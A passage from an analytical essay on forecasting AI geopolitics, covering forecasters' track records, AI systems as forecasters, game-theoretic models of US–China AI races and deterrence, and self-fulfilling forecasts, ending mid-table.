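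Etel Solingen suggests that the generalists relied too much on one theory, which holds that states cannot count on anyone else to protect them, so a rich country with nuclear-armed neighbours should want its own bomb. Forecasters who reason this way give higher estimates for Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and tend to expect as many nuclear powers as Kennedy feared. The specialists also considered domestic politics and the strength of sanctions. One of them wrote in 1997 that many states could build the bomb but that powerful forces deterred them, and named South Asia and North Korea as places where nationalism would outweigh sanctions.

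A simple rule is harder to beat than guessing. Five of the 42 proliferation questions, or 12%, ended in a declared bomb within 25 years. Someone who knew this figure in advance and gave it for every country would have had a Brier score of 0.12 × 0.88, or about 0.11. The specialists scored about 0.05 on their 25-year forecasts. Forecasters also showed some skill on borders, but much less. There, 23% of the questions ended in a change, so the same method scores about 0.17, and the forecasters scored about 0.15.

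The samples were tiny, and the five positive answers came from only three countries, because the researchers asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both years. India's nuclear tests in May 1998 also helped cause Pakistan's later that month. The specialists may have been unlucky with Iran. They gave it a 52% chance of building a bomb, and their advantage would have grown slightly if it had. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had then followed Iran, everyone's scores would have been much worse, though the specialists would still have been ahead.

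### Why slow change is easier to forecast

Tetlock and colleagues chose topics where between 5% and 25% of cases changed over 25 years. They wanted questions that were neither hopeless nor trivial, but the choice favoured the forecasters. If an event has the same small chance f of happening each year, its chance of happening within T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T

In the study, the rate for nuclear weapons was about 12% over 25 years, or a yearly chance of 0.5%. A forecaster who predicted no change anywhere would have been right about 88% of the time.

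Now take an invented policy that a government can switch on or off, with a chance p of switching each quarter. The chance that the policy is the same n quarters from now as it is today is

(1 + (1 − 2p)^n) / 2

If the chance that a policy changes in any quarter is p = 0.25, today's policy is a good guide to next quarter's, because there is a 75% chance they will be the same. The chance that the policy in two years will match today's is only 50.2%, so knowing today's policy is almost no help in predicting it.

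Nuclear weapons were also a favourable subject because a country usually takes years to assemble the fissile material, engineers and money it needs, so some of the evidence about 2010 was already visible in 1997. Borders, however, can change through civil war, invasion, a referendum or a negotiated deal, and few people know enough about Sudan, Quebec and the Caucasus to judge them all. The political scientist Daniel Treisman calls this a difference in causal regularity. He argues that expertise helps most when the causes are regular enough for specialists to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them.

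Some questions about AI resemble those about nuclear proliferation. A country that will make its own leading-edge chips in 2036 probably has factories, suppliers and trained engineers today, so a specialist should be able to rank the candidates well. It is much harder to forecast whether a president will take control of an AI company, or whether Washington and Beijing will agree to inspect each other's data centres. These decisions could come quickly, and there are hardly any past cases from which to estimate how often they happen, whereas proliferation specialists in 1997 had half a century of nuclear history to learn from.

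A good record of forecasting slow change is also weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare disasters. In 1997 the specialists put the chance of someone using a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5%, and generalists put it at 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. Had there been a nuclear war in that time, their Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the generalists' 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues therefore recommend logarithmic scoring for catastrophes, which gives a forecaster a penalty of −ln(f) for assigning probability f to something that happens. Giving 1% instead of 10% to a war that then breaks out raises the Brier penalty only from 0.81 to 0.98, but it doubles the logarithmic penalty from 2.3 to 4.6.

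### The same forecasters on technology and politics

Few people have made both technical and political forecasts about AI in enough detail to compare them. Leopold Aschenbrenner did so in *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. His technical forecasts have held up well. Computing power and algorithms have improved at roughly the pace he expected, and investment has grown faster. His forecast that AI would bring in $100 billion a year by mid-2026 looked clearly wrong in March 2026, but by July OpenAI and Anthropic together were bringing in that much.

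His political forecasts look weaker or are not yet due. He expected open models to fade as leading companies kept their methods secret, but the best open models, most of them Chinese, are only months behind theirs. He also expected the Chinese state to make an enormous effort to catch up, including by stealing American secrets. Beijing supports AI in many ways, but Chinese companies spend far less on it than American ones. Large-scale espionage may have happened without becoming public. He expected the US government to start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028, which it has not done, though it still has time.

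Readers who published grades for Aschenbrenner's essay in 2026 had an AI model do much of the checking, and other readers disputed their verdict on open models. The essay made only about eight main forecasts, and several are unresolved, so nobody can use them to show that Aschenbrenner is worse at forecasting politics than technology. But he had better evidence for his technical forecasts, which extended a decade of data on computing power. He had no similar trend to extend for his forecast of a government AGI project, which depended on officials coming to share his view of AI.

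The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, offers a larger sample. Each edition makes about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades those from the previous edition, counting a partly correct prediction as half a hit. The right-hand column below adds the ten grades in the 2026 edition, which State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists.

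| Topic | Score in July 2026 | Score with the 2026 grades |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 63% of 16 | 64% of 18 |
| Policy | 67% of 6 | 64% of 7 |
| Geopolitics | 38% of 4 | 43% of 7 |

The gap between research and geopolitics in July could easily be chance. If one of the two geopolitical misses had been a hit, geopolitics would also have scored 63%. Policy did as well as research throughout, which doesn't fit the idea that governments are especially hard to predict.

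The topic labels are also loose. The geopolitics category includes a prediction about a research breakthrough in China, while the hardware category includes one about the US-China trade war reaching Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers. By a rough count, 11 of the 69 predictions needed a government or an international body to act. Two were hits, five were partly right and four were misses, for a score of 41%. One of the hits was a prediction of little change, that global AI governance would make limited progress beyond voluntary commitments. With 11 cases, the difference from the score for research predictions is still small enough to be luck.

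The forecasters think they usually get the direction right and the date wrong. Their 2018 trade war prediction had not come true after one year, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American policy towards China. A forecast that comes true three years late may still be useful to a company deciding where to build a factory, but it is much less useful to a trader or a diplomat.

### American chip sales to China

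Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Democrats and Republicans both supported the controls, and the Biden administration tightened them several times, so the obvious forecast at the start of 2025 was that they would keep getting stricter.

In early April 2025, news outlets reported that the Trump administration had dropped a plan to restrict the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just attended a dinner at the president's club in Florida. Within a week, Nvidia disclosed that the government now required a licence to sell the H20 to China, which in practice stopped sales.

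The government reversed course in July. After Huang met President Trump, Nvidia announced that officials had assured it they would grant the licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales, an arrangement with little precedent. In December Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could also sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government receiving 25%.

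*How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, by McGuire, Duffy and colleagues at the Council on Foreign Relations, includes forecasts of what would follow the decision. McGuire estimated that it could add two to three years' worth of growth to China's domestic AI computing power in 2026 alone, and he expected growing pressure from both parties to reverse it. Horowitz was unsure whether the sales would help Chinese companies compete at the frontier or weaken China's incentive to invest in its own AI industry, but he thought the first was more likely.

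These forecasts depended on China buying the chips. In 2025, after Washington allowed H20 sales, Chinese officials urged companies not to buy them, and Nvidia sold hardly any that autumn. Beijing then discouraged and delayed imports of the H200 as well, apparently to protect demand for Huawei's chips. The American government tightened China's access to advanced chips again in November 2026, as McGuire had hoped, but that was almost a year after the H200 decision, and it is unclear how much congressional pressure contributed. Congress's annual defence bill in December 2025 had left out a measure that would have made chipmakers serve American customers first.

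Trump made the main decisions of 2025 himself, and he could make them quickly because export licences need no vote in Congress. This made the policy hard to predict, but parts of it were consistent. None of the 2025 decisions let Nvidia sell its newest generation of chips to China. Trump had often treated tariffs as something to trade for money or concessions. A good forecaster might have expected him to treat chip controls the same way, keeping the best chips at home and bargaining over the rest. Probably no one could have predicted the month of each decision or the 15% share.

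### AI systems as political forecasters

AI systems now do about as well as skilled people on short-term forecasting questions, including many about politics. In summer 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus set ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won by 0.26 points a question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). Professionals had won by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. However, four of the ten professionals in the summer contest beat every individual bot.

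A second test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes an earlier round in which the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters had 0.081 (lower is better). The institute extrapolated the trend and expected AI systems to match superforecasters in late 2026. Slightly ahead of that date, in July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

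The superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human score. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute itself says its estimate gets less reliable over time.

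Another problem with the market questions is that participants saw the current market price, so copying it was already a good strategy. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026, including superforecasters, and found none that had demonstrably beaten the price. Parity between people and machines on these questions may therefore mean mostly that both stayed close to the market price. The Metaculus contest is better evidence because the professionals and the bots competed in the same season.

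Robert de Neufville, an experienced forecaster, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on political questions. He reversed his view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). By then he was working with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, but the results he cites are public. On 20 August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first. He attributes this largely to how much research the systems can do. For a question about Ethiopia, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the electoral board's documents. It can also check how often similar events have happened, where a person with less time would rely on judgment.

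These contests cover much shorter periods than most geopolitical forecasts about AI. Metaculus says the questions in its spring tournament all had answers by May, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that ForecastBench's resolved questions skew towards the shortest periods. ForecastBench also mixes political questions with ones about share prices and economic statistics. An AI system that excels at forecasting a parliament's vote next month may be no better than a person at forecasting what that parliament will do in 2036.

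Officials also need to know what would change the outcome. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, November 2026) lists conditional forecasts first among the things AI forecasters have yet to prove they can do. A single probability may not be enough, as a hypothetical example from Tetlock and colleagues shows. In 1997, one forecaster gives North Korea's government a 20% chance of surviving ten years, and a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it does. Another gives it a 90% chance of surviving and a 20% chance of getting the bomb if it does. Both put the chance of a North Korean bomb at 18%, but the first should advise a president to prepare for collapse and the second to plan for a long standoff.

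### Choice and regularity

Political forecasts are compatible with leaders' freedom to choose, because a choice can be likely without being inevitable. Someone might doubt all such forecasts on the grounds that, if Trump could have refused Huang in July 2025, nobody could have known he would agree. But a forecaster only needed to estimate how likely he was to agree. Similarly, people who are free to skip breakfast still eat it most mornings, and a forecaster can give them a 90% chance of eating it tomorrow without denying their freedom.

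In some ways, governments have less freedom than individuals. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so a president who wanted a binding AI treaty with China would need support from many senators in the other party. Horowitz predicted that large binding international agreements on AI would be unlikely in 2026, and so far he has been right. The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk and to open a channel for serious incidents, neither of which requires Senate approval.

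Interests also make choices more predictable. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita forecasts decisions by estimating what each party wants, how much influence it has and how much it cares about the issue. In 1995 Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst, reported that the method's forecasts had been right about 90% of the time. The agency's analysts were right about as often without it, but their forecasts were less specific. The CIA chose the questions and judged the answers itself, so the 90% figure may be too high, but it is still hard to reconcile with the view that political choices can't be forecast.

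Past behavior also helps forecasters, because most governments do next year roughly what they did this year. However, forecasters who rely on this will miss the decisions that matter most. In 1971 President Nixon, who had built his career on opposing communism, announced that he would visit China. In 1977 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, flew to Jerusalem to address Israel's parliament while the two countries were still formally at war. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall, although his predecessors had sent tanks to save them. A forecaster who gave each of these events a 2% chance could still have had an excellent average score, since most unlikely events do not happen.

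Only a few people will decide whether the United States and China restrain their AI programmes, so a single unusual leader can change the result. Their individual choices do not cancel out, as those of the many producers and buyers of solar panels partly do.

Formal rules are not always a safe guide either. Duffy, in the Council on Foreign Relations collection, expected the European Union's requirements for high-risk AI systems to take effect in August 2026, as the law then said. In July an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The State of AI Report predicted in 2024 that Europe would soften the law's early implementation, and in 2025 it graded that prediction partly right. The prediction was based on the interests of lawmakers who were worried about overreaching, which were a better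 guide on this question than the published timetable.

Government decisions can be forecast to some extent, but some are harder to predict than others. Decisions are easier to predict if many people have to agree, if the interests behind them are stable and if there are many similar cases. Forecasters can be fairly confident that the US Senate will not approve a binding AI treaty with China in 2027, but much less confident about which chips the president will let Nvidia sell there by the end of that year.

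## Why the same technology can lead rivals to different outcomes

A forecaster might understand two governments well and still not know what they will do to each other. In the 1980s Argentina and Brazil, long-standing rivals, were both learning to enrich uranium. Their presidents began visiting each other's formerly secret plants, and in 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency to inspect them. India and Pakistan had similar technology, but both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The two pairs' circumstances also differed, since India and Pakistan had fought three wars and still disputed Kashmir. But game theory shows that pairs of rivals could reach outcomes this different even with identical technology and interests.

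### A race between two states

Suppose states A and B each choose whether to race towards AGI or hold back. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4 each | A gets 0, B gets L |
| A races | A gets L, B gets 0 | 2 each |

L is what a state gains by racing alone, so it measures how decisive a lead would be. Let q be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will restrain. Restraint is at least as good for A as racing if

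4q ≥ Lq + 2(1 − q)

When L is 4 or less, restraint is at least as good for A as racing only if q is at least 2/(6 − L). If L is 3, A must be at least two-thirds sure that B will show restraint. At 70% confidence, A's average payoff is 2.8 from restraint and 2.7 from racing, but at 60% it is 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing.

B makes the same calculation about A. If both expect restraint, both restrain, and if both expect a race, both race, so their expectations prove correct in either case. Both outcomes are equilibria, because neither state gains by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. A forecaster who knew the technology, the payoffs and that both leaders were rational would still have two possible predictions.

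If L is above 4, racing is better whatever the other state does. Both states race and get 2 each, although both would prefer to get 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and its outcome is easy to predict. This case also best fits the idea that competition forces states to adopt technology.

Leaders' beliefs about L determine which of these games the states are playing, and nobody can measure L before someone has built the technology. If A thinks L is 5, A will race. B may think L is 3 and prefer mutual restraint, but if B knows A's view, B will race too. Suspicion can have the same effect. Suppose both states think L is 3, but each sees a 40% chance that the other thinks it is 5. Then neither can be more than 60% sure that the other will hold back, so both race.

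The payoff to the state left behind also matters. Keep L at 3, but suppose falling behind is worth −4 instead of 0. A state then needs to be 86% sure that its rival will restrain before it does the same. If falling behind is worth 1.5, it needs to be only 33% sure. A country can therefore make restraint easier by reducing the harm of falling behind. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a similar recommendation in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare its forces to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, whoever is ahead.

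### How danger changes the race

A race to AGI could also harm the winner. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, include this possibility. In their model one of two countries is certain to build AGI. The first gets F and the second gets a smaller amount, S. A cautious country has a chance x, below one half, of beating a country that races. If either country races, both suffer a harm c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

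(0.5 − x)(F − S) > c

The left side is what a country gains by racing against a cautious rival. If F is 10, S is 2 and x is 0.25, that gain is 2. Both countries race if c is 1. If c is 3, mutual caution and mutual racing are both equilibria.

In this model, countries could still race when the danger exceeds the gain, because a single racer creates the whole danger. A country that slows down alone loses ground without becoming any safer. If each racer instead added its own harm of 3, holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the racing equilibrium would disappear. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that an assumption like this could change the results. A forecast of racing therefore depends on both the size of the danger and how it grows with the number of racers.

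A second version of the model suggests that restraint is easier to agree on while AGI seems far off. In this version, AGI may arrive in any period, and countries earn something from ordinary AI until it does. Suppose racing brings a net gain of 1 when AGI arrives, but caution earns 0.2 more in every period before that. If each country picks one pace and keeps to it, mutual caution is stable when AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each period, but not when the chance is 25%.

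*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from 2026 by a philosophy teacher, asks how likely a catastrophe must be before mutual restraint is stable. If w is the value of winning and d is the size of the loss in a catastrophe, both compared with nobody building superintelligence, the answer is a probability above

w / (w + d)

If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, which is no higher than the risk that the heads of Anthropic and xAI have publicly given. The post concludes that an agreement is possible in principle. It also correctly points out that the formula does not include how bad losing is. But, as in the first game, the worse losing is, the more each side needs to trust the other before it holds back.

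One reader replied that a leader who expects superintelligence to extend his life might value winning much more than the post assumes. A larger problem is that the two governments have the same view of the danger in both models. If one government puts the risk at 20% and the other at 1%, the second may race, and the first may then decide that its caution achieves nothing.

### The security dilemma

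A security dilemma exists when steps that one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe and provoke a response. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is most severe when attacking is easier than defending and other states cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

AI makes the second condition likely. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of papers from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In it, Sarah Kreps points out that AI has no visible indicator like a missile count, since most progress is in data, code and private computing clusters. An AI system that helps a country find and fix flaws in its own software can also find flaws in a rival's.

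In the race game, an ambiguous step makes the other side less trusting. Suppose a government puts the chance that its rival is holding back at 75%, then sees the rival build a huge data centre. A state that was holding back would build one 50% of the time, for its economy, and a racing state would build one 90% of the time. The government should now lower its estimate to 62.5%. With L at 3, that is just below the two-thirds it needs to hold back itself, so it starts to race, even though the rival may have wanted only faster economic growth.

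Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection, propose making military AI easier to recognise. They think an ordinary arms control treaty would fail, because inspectors who looked closely enough to catch cheating would also learn military and commercial secrets. They suggest that the leading states and companies form a kind of cartel and require military systems to use distinct hardware, watermarks or safety protocols. This could help with drones and other weapons, but it would help less with a race to AGI, because a general system could do military work without being part of a weapon.

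### Why rational states fight

War is destructive, so two rational states should prefer a settlement that gives each side what it could expect to win by fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fight anyway.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. The first would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would suffer losses worth 10 from fighting. War is then worth 50 to the first state and 30 to the second. Any division that gives the first state between 50 and 70, and the second the rest, is better for both than war.

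One of Fearon's explanations for war is private information. Each state knows more than its rival about its own strength and determination, and has a reason to exaggerate both to get a better deal. As a result, its rival may not believe an honest warning. Secret AI capabilities could make this worse. A state with a cyber weapon that could disable its rival's air defences might want to reveal it to get a better settlement, but the rival could then fix the flaw the weapon exploits.

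His other main explanation, the commitment problem, does not require uncertainty. Suppose the 100 is spread evenly over ten years, and the second state is about to acquire AI that will cut the first state's chance of winning from 60% to 20% after the first year. A war now would settle who gets everything for all ten years, so it is still worth 50 to the first state. If that state waits, it can get at most 10 in the first year. After that, its rival could gain 0.8 × 90 − 10 = 62 by fighting, so it would never accept less. That leaves the first state at most 28 of the remaining 90, for a total of 38, so it does better to attack now.

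Both states would be better off with a lasting 60–40 division, but the rising state cannot guarantee that it will keep to it after it becomes stronger. If AI could shift power this quickly, the most dangerous moment might come before anyone has the decisive technology.

#### The limits on predicting war

*War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke, 1999) draws on the role of uncertainty in Fearon's theory to argue that forecasters can't reliably tell from public information which crises will end in war. If researchers found a reliable public sign of war, the leaders involved could see it too. They would adjust their demands until they no longer had a reason to fight, or until they were again unsure what the other side would accept. The conditions that precede wars must therefore also exist in crises that end peacefully. Public news rarely helps an investor beat the stock market for a similar reason.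 The "error term" in the title is whatever a statistical model leaves unexplained.

Gartzke thinks researchers might become good at anticipating crises, but hardly better than chance at predicting which ones become wars. In that second task, a forecaster could still be calibrated but would have an AUC close to 0.5.

This argument is strongest for wars that begin because of private information. A commitment problem can be visible to everyone, as when a state is openly building a weapon that its neighbour cannot tolerate. The argument also assumes that leaders use the available information well. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same collection as Kreps, thinks that bad decisions by clever leaders with reasonably good information have contributed a lot to major wars. If so, an outsider could sometimes predict the mistake.

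This is hard to settle with data. Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, found a mistake in the original proof, and correcting it appears to make large samples less useful for testing rational explanations of war.

### Sabotage and the threat of it

In the games so far, a state can only race or hold back, but real states can also damage each other's AI projects. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a series of games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but both countries end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry worse. The last addition is risks that build up for both countries, such as misuse and misalignment, and it is the only one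 that could create conditions for cooperation.

Rivals who face the same choice repeatedly often find it easier to cooperate, because they can punish a betrayal later. In Abraham and colleagues' model, repetition can sustain mutual caution if AGI seems distant and caution brings better results in the meantime. But the threat of later punishment does little to deter a rival that might by then have a decisive weapon.

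In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of sabotage could instead keep the peace. They called their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction and modelled it on nuclear deterrence. Any state that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone would have to expect its rivals to disable the project, perhaps with a cyberattack or, in the extreme, a strike on its data centres.

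In the race game, this threat lowers L. Suppose a lead is worth 5, but a racer whose project is sabotaged gets only 1. If sabotage has a 50% chance of succeeding, racing alone is worth 3 on average, and mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. Any chance above 25% would be enough. The threat can therefore work even if sabotage would often fail, as long as the state considering a race believes its rivals would attempt it.

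Critics doubt that a state would believe a rival's threat to attack its AI programme. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, does not find the threat credible and prefers mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, say it is unclear whether cyberattacks alone could stop a rival's programme. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. Leaders who have never seen superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. But if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly, they might take much larger risks, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

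Mueller's analysis of preventive attacks suggests that a state can deny a small act of sabotage, but that such an act may not delay a rival's AI project much. An attack large enough to stop the project would be hard to hide and could start a war. Mutual deterrence also requires both sides to leave their AI systems exposed to attack, while the threat gives each a reason to protect them. But Mueller argues that a state that is losing has less to fear from retaliation, because its own AI industry is worth less than the one it would destroy.

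Deterrence by sabotage therefore seems most plausible against a large project that takes years and that rivals can watch. It would be much less reliable against a secret project, or one that went from an ordinary lead to a decisive one within months. Deterrence could also fail as it does in Root's first game, where each side would rather sabotage the other than refrain and the result is constant attacks.

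### Would moving faster be safer?

Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when nobody knows how far rivals have got or what they intend. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would shorten this period. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to simulate how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, and shared simulations might prevent misunderstandings.

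Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the next paper that competition makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. In 2025 AI companies typically gave outside testers a few days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier some had held models back for many months. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate before people can intervene. Nuclear powers had years to develop hotlines and doctrines, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks.

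Their disagreement is partly about how the speed of development affects the risk of war. Suppose development takes 20 years and carries a 1% risk of war each year, for a total risk of about 18%. If racing shortens development to five years, the total risk falls only if the yearly risk stays below about 3.9%. At 3% a year the total is 14%, but at 5% it is 23%. Nobody knows the real figures. In 2025 Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is only a few years away, racing can shorten the ambiguous period by much less.

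Kreps's argument also assumes that governments and rival companies can see test results, the scale of training runs and other signs of progress. She acknowledges that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it reveals its progress and its rival does not. A race also makes secrecy more tempting. Kreps makes a good case for openness, but her case for speed is weaker, because slow development that rivals could observe would also reduce misunderstandings and would leave more time to test AI systems.

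#### Nuclear deterrence

A lead in AGI would be decisive if it let a country destroy or block all of its rival's nuclear weapons. Fearon, the author of the 1995 theory of war, thinks this is very unlikely. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to work without a realistic test, and one surviving submarine could destroy several cities. The defender could also add decoys, disconnect command systems from outside networks, smuggle weapons into the attacker's country, or put missile submarines in a large lake that the attacker's navy couldn't reach.

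Fearon uses North Korea to show why wealth would not be decisive either. Its economy is tiny compared with the American one, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. By the same reasoning, a country that grew very rich through AGI still could not safely conquer a nuclear power. Fearon is more worried that AGI would help individuals and small groups make biological weapons or spread distrust. He also accepts that fear of a first strike could set off a costly and risky arms race.

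Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. People guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. This warning is fair, but it gives no reason to expect one outcome more than another. Fearon's reasons are more specific, and several would apply even to a very intelligent attacker, who still could not test a full first strike. They justify a low but nonzero probability of a successful disarming strike.

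Even a mistaken fear of such a strike can be dangerous, because leaders act on what they believe. Mueller therefore advises the United States, as the leader in AI, not to exaggerate the military power that AGI would bring. He also notes that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy the technology and hope to use it better. In the race game, a state that can copy quickly loses little by coming second, so it has less reason to race or attack.

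#### Three ways to lose

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers for a country that races: its rival may win, the race may lead to war, or people may lose control of superintelligence. The third differs from the others because the leading country could cause the disaster and still suffer from it. Racing makes losing control more likely by taking time and money from safety research and discouraging rivals from working together on it.

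Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the same danger to argue for racing. If the United States has a healthy lead, he says, it can use some of that time to make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and that Washington would really slow down when it mattered. Their doubts seem reasonable, since the fear that made a country race would also make it reluctant to give up part of its lead. A large lead could still help, but a two-month lead would leave little time for safety work.

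One recommendation is for rivals to share the results of safety research even without a wider agreement. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Sharing safety research needs less trust than a mutual slowdown, since a country benefits if its rival keeps control of the rival's own AI, whatever else the rival does. Sharing might not help if the safety methods also made AI systems more capable, or if a government felt so much safer that it raced harder.

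### The assumptions behind each forecast

These conclusions differ mainly because they start from different assumptions:

| Conclusion | Assumption it depends on most |
|---|---|
| Both states will race | Each government thinks a lead is worth more than the danger it brings |
| Mutual restraint can last | Each side is confident enough that the other is restraining |
| The threat of sabotage will deter a bid for dominance | Rivals would notice the bid in time and dare to act |
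| Faster development is safer | Rivals can see each other's progress |
| A race makes disaster more likely | Developers under pressure take less care |
| AGI will not undo nuclear deterrence | A superintelligent attacker still could not be sure of destroying every weapon |
| Preventive war is unlikely | Leaders doubt that a rival is close to a decisive lead |

There is some evidence about what the governments believe. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy and tight controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race nor public signs that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They also think American sales of advanced chips to China show that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. This evidence is incomplete, since a government could hide a serious programme. Beijing might also start racing if it became convinced that Washington already was.

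A forecaster can include this uncertainty explicitly. Suppose there is a 40% chance that at least one government believes a lead would be decisive and that the other knows this, so both race. In the remaining 60% of cases, both governments see a stag hunt, and they are equally likely to both race or both hold back. The total probability of a race is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%. Speeches, budgets and intelligence reports can help to estimate the 40%. The even split is harder to improve because the payoffs don't determine which equilibrium the governments will reach. A forecaster needs evidence of what each government expects from the other, such as whether they have kept earlier agreements and whether either has let the other carry out inspections.

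## Forecasts that change what they forecast

In a stag hunt, each government's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and a published forecast can change those expectations. If a respected forecaster predicts that China will race to AGI, officials in Washington may become more willing to race, and Beijing may respond in kind. It is unclear whether such a reflexive forecast can ever be correct, because the probability changes once people read it.

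### Merton's bank

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) imagined a sound American bank in 1932 with plenty of cash. A false rumour spreads that it is insolvent. No bank can repay all its depositors at once, so when enough of them try to withdraw their savings, the bank fails, and the rumour comes true within two days.

The sociologist Robert Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In one of his examples, two nations believe war between them is inevitable, so each builds up arms to counter the other, and the expectation of war helps to cause one. A prophecy can also be self-defeating, as when a forecast that a road will be clear attracts enough drivers to block it. Astronomical forecasts have neither effect, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit.

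By this definition, the belief must have been false at first. The bank's failure alone cannot show that it was, because whoever started the rumour can cite the failure as proof. Merton used a real case to suggest a better test. White trade unionists justified excluding Black workers by calling them strikebreakers, but Black strikebreakers had almost disappeared in industries where unions had begun to admit Black workers. The unions that admitted Black workers may have differed in other ways, but the near disappearance of Black strikebreakers there is still good evidence that exclusion had caused much of the strikebreaking.

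### Whether a published forecast can be correct

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible. He thought any forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so make itself wrong (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*).

Two papers from 1954 showed that this does not follow. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied prices. Herbert Simon studied elections, where a poll may attract voters to the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or to the one behind (an underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which influence nobody, from public ones. Let f be the published probability of an event and g(f) its true probability after people have reacted. A public forecast is correct if

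g(f) = f

Mathematicians call such a value of f a fixed point. At least one exists if g is continuous, which means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the true probability jump. Because g(f) is a probability, the difference g(f) − f is at least zero when f = 0 and at most zero when f = 1. The difference is also continuous, so it must equal zero for some f from 0 to 1, and that forecast is correct.

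### Forecasting that a rival will race

Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability f that a rival will race. The table shows the true probability that results from three invented reactions.

| Published forecast | Pull towards the forecast: g(f) = 0.2 + 0.6f | Tipping: g(f) = f²(3 − 2f) | Prevention if f is 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |
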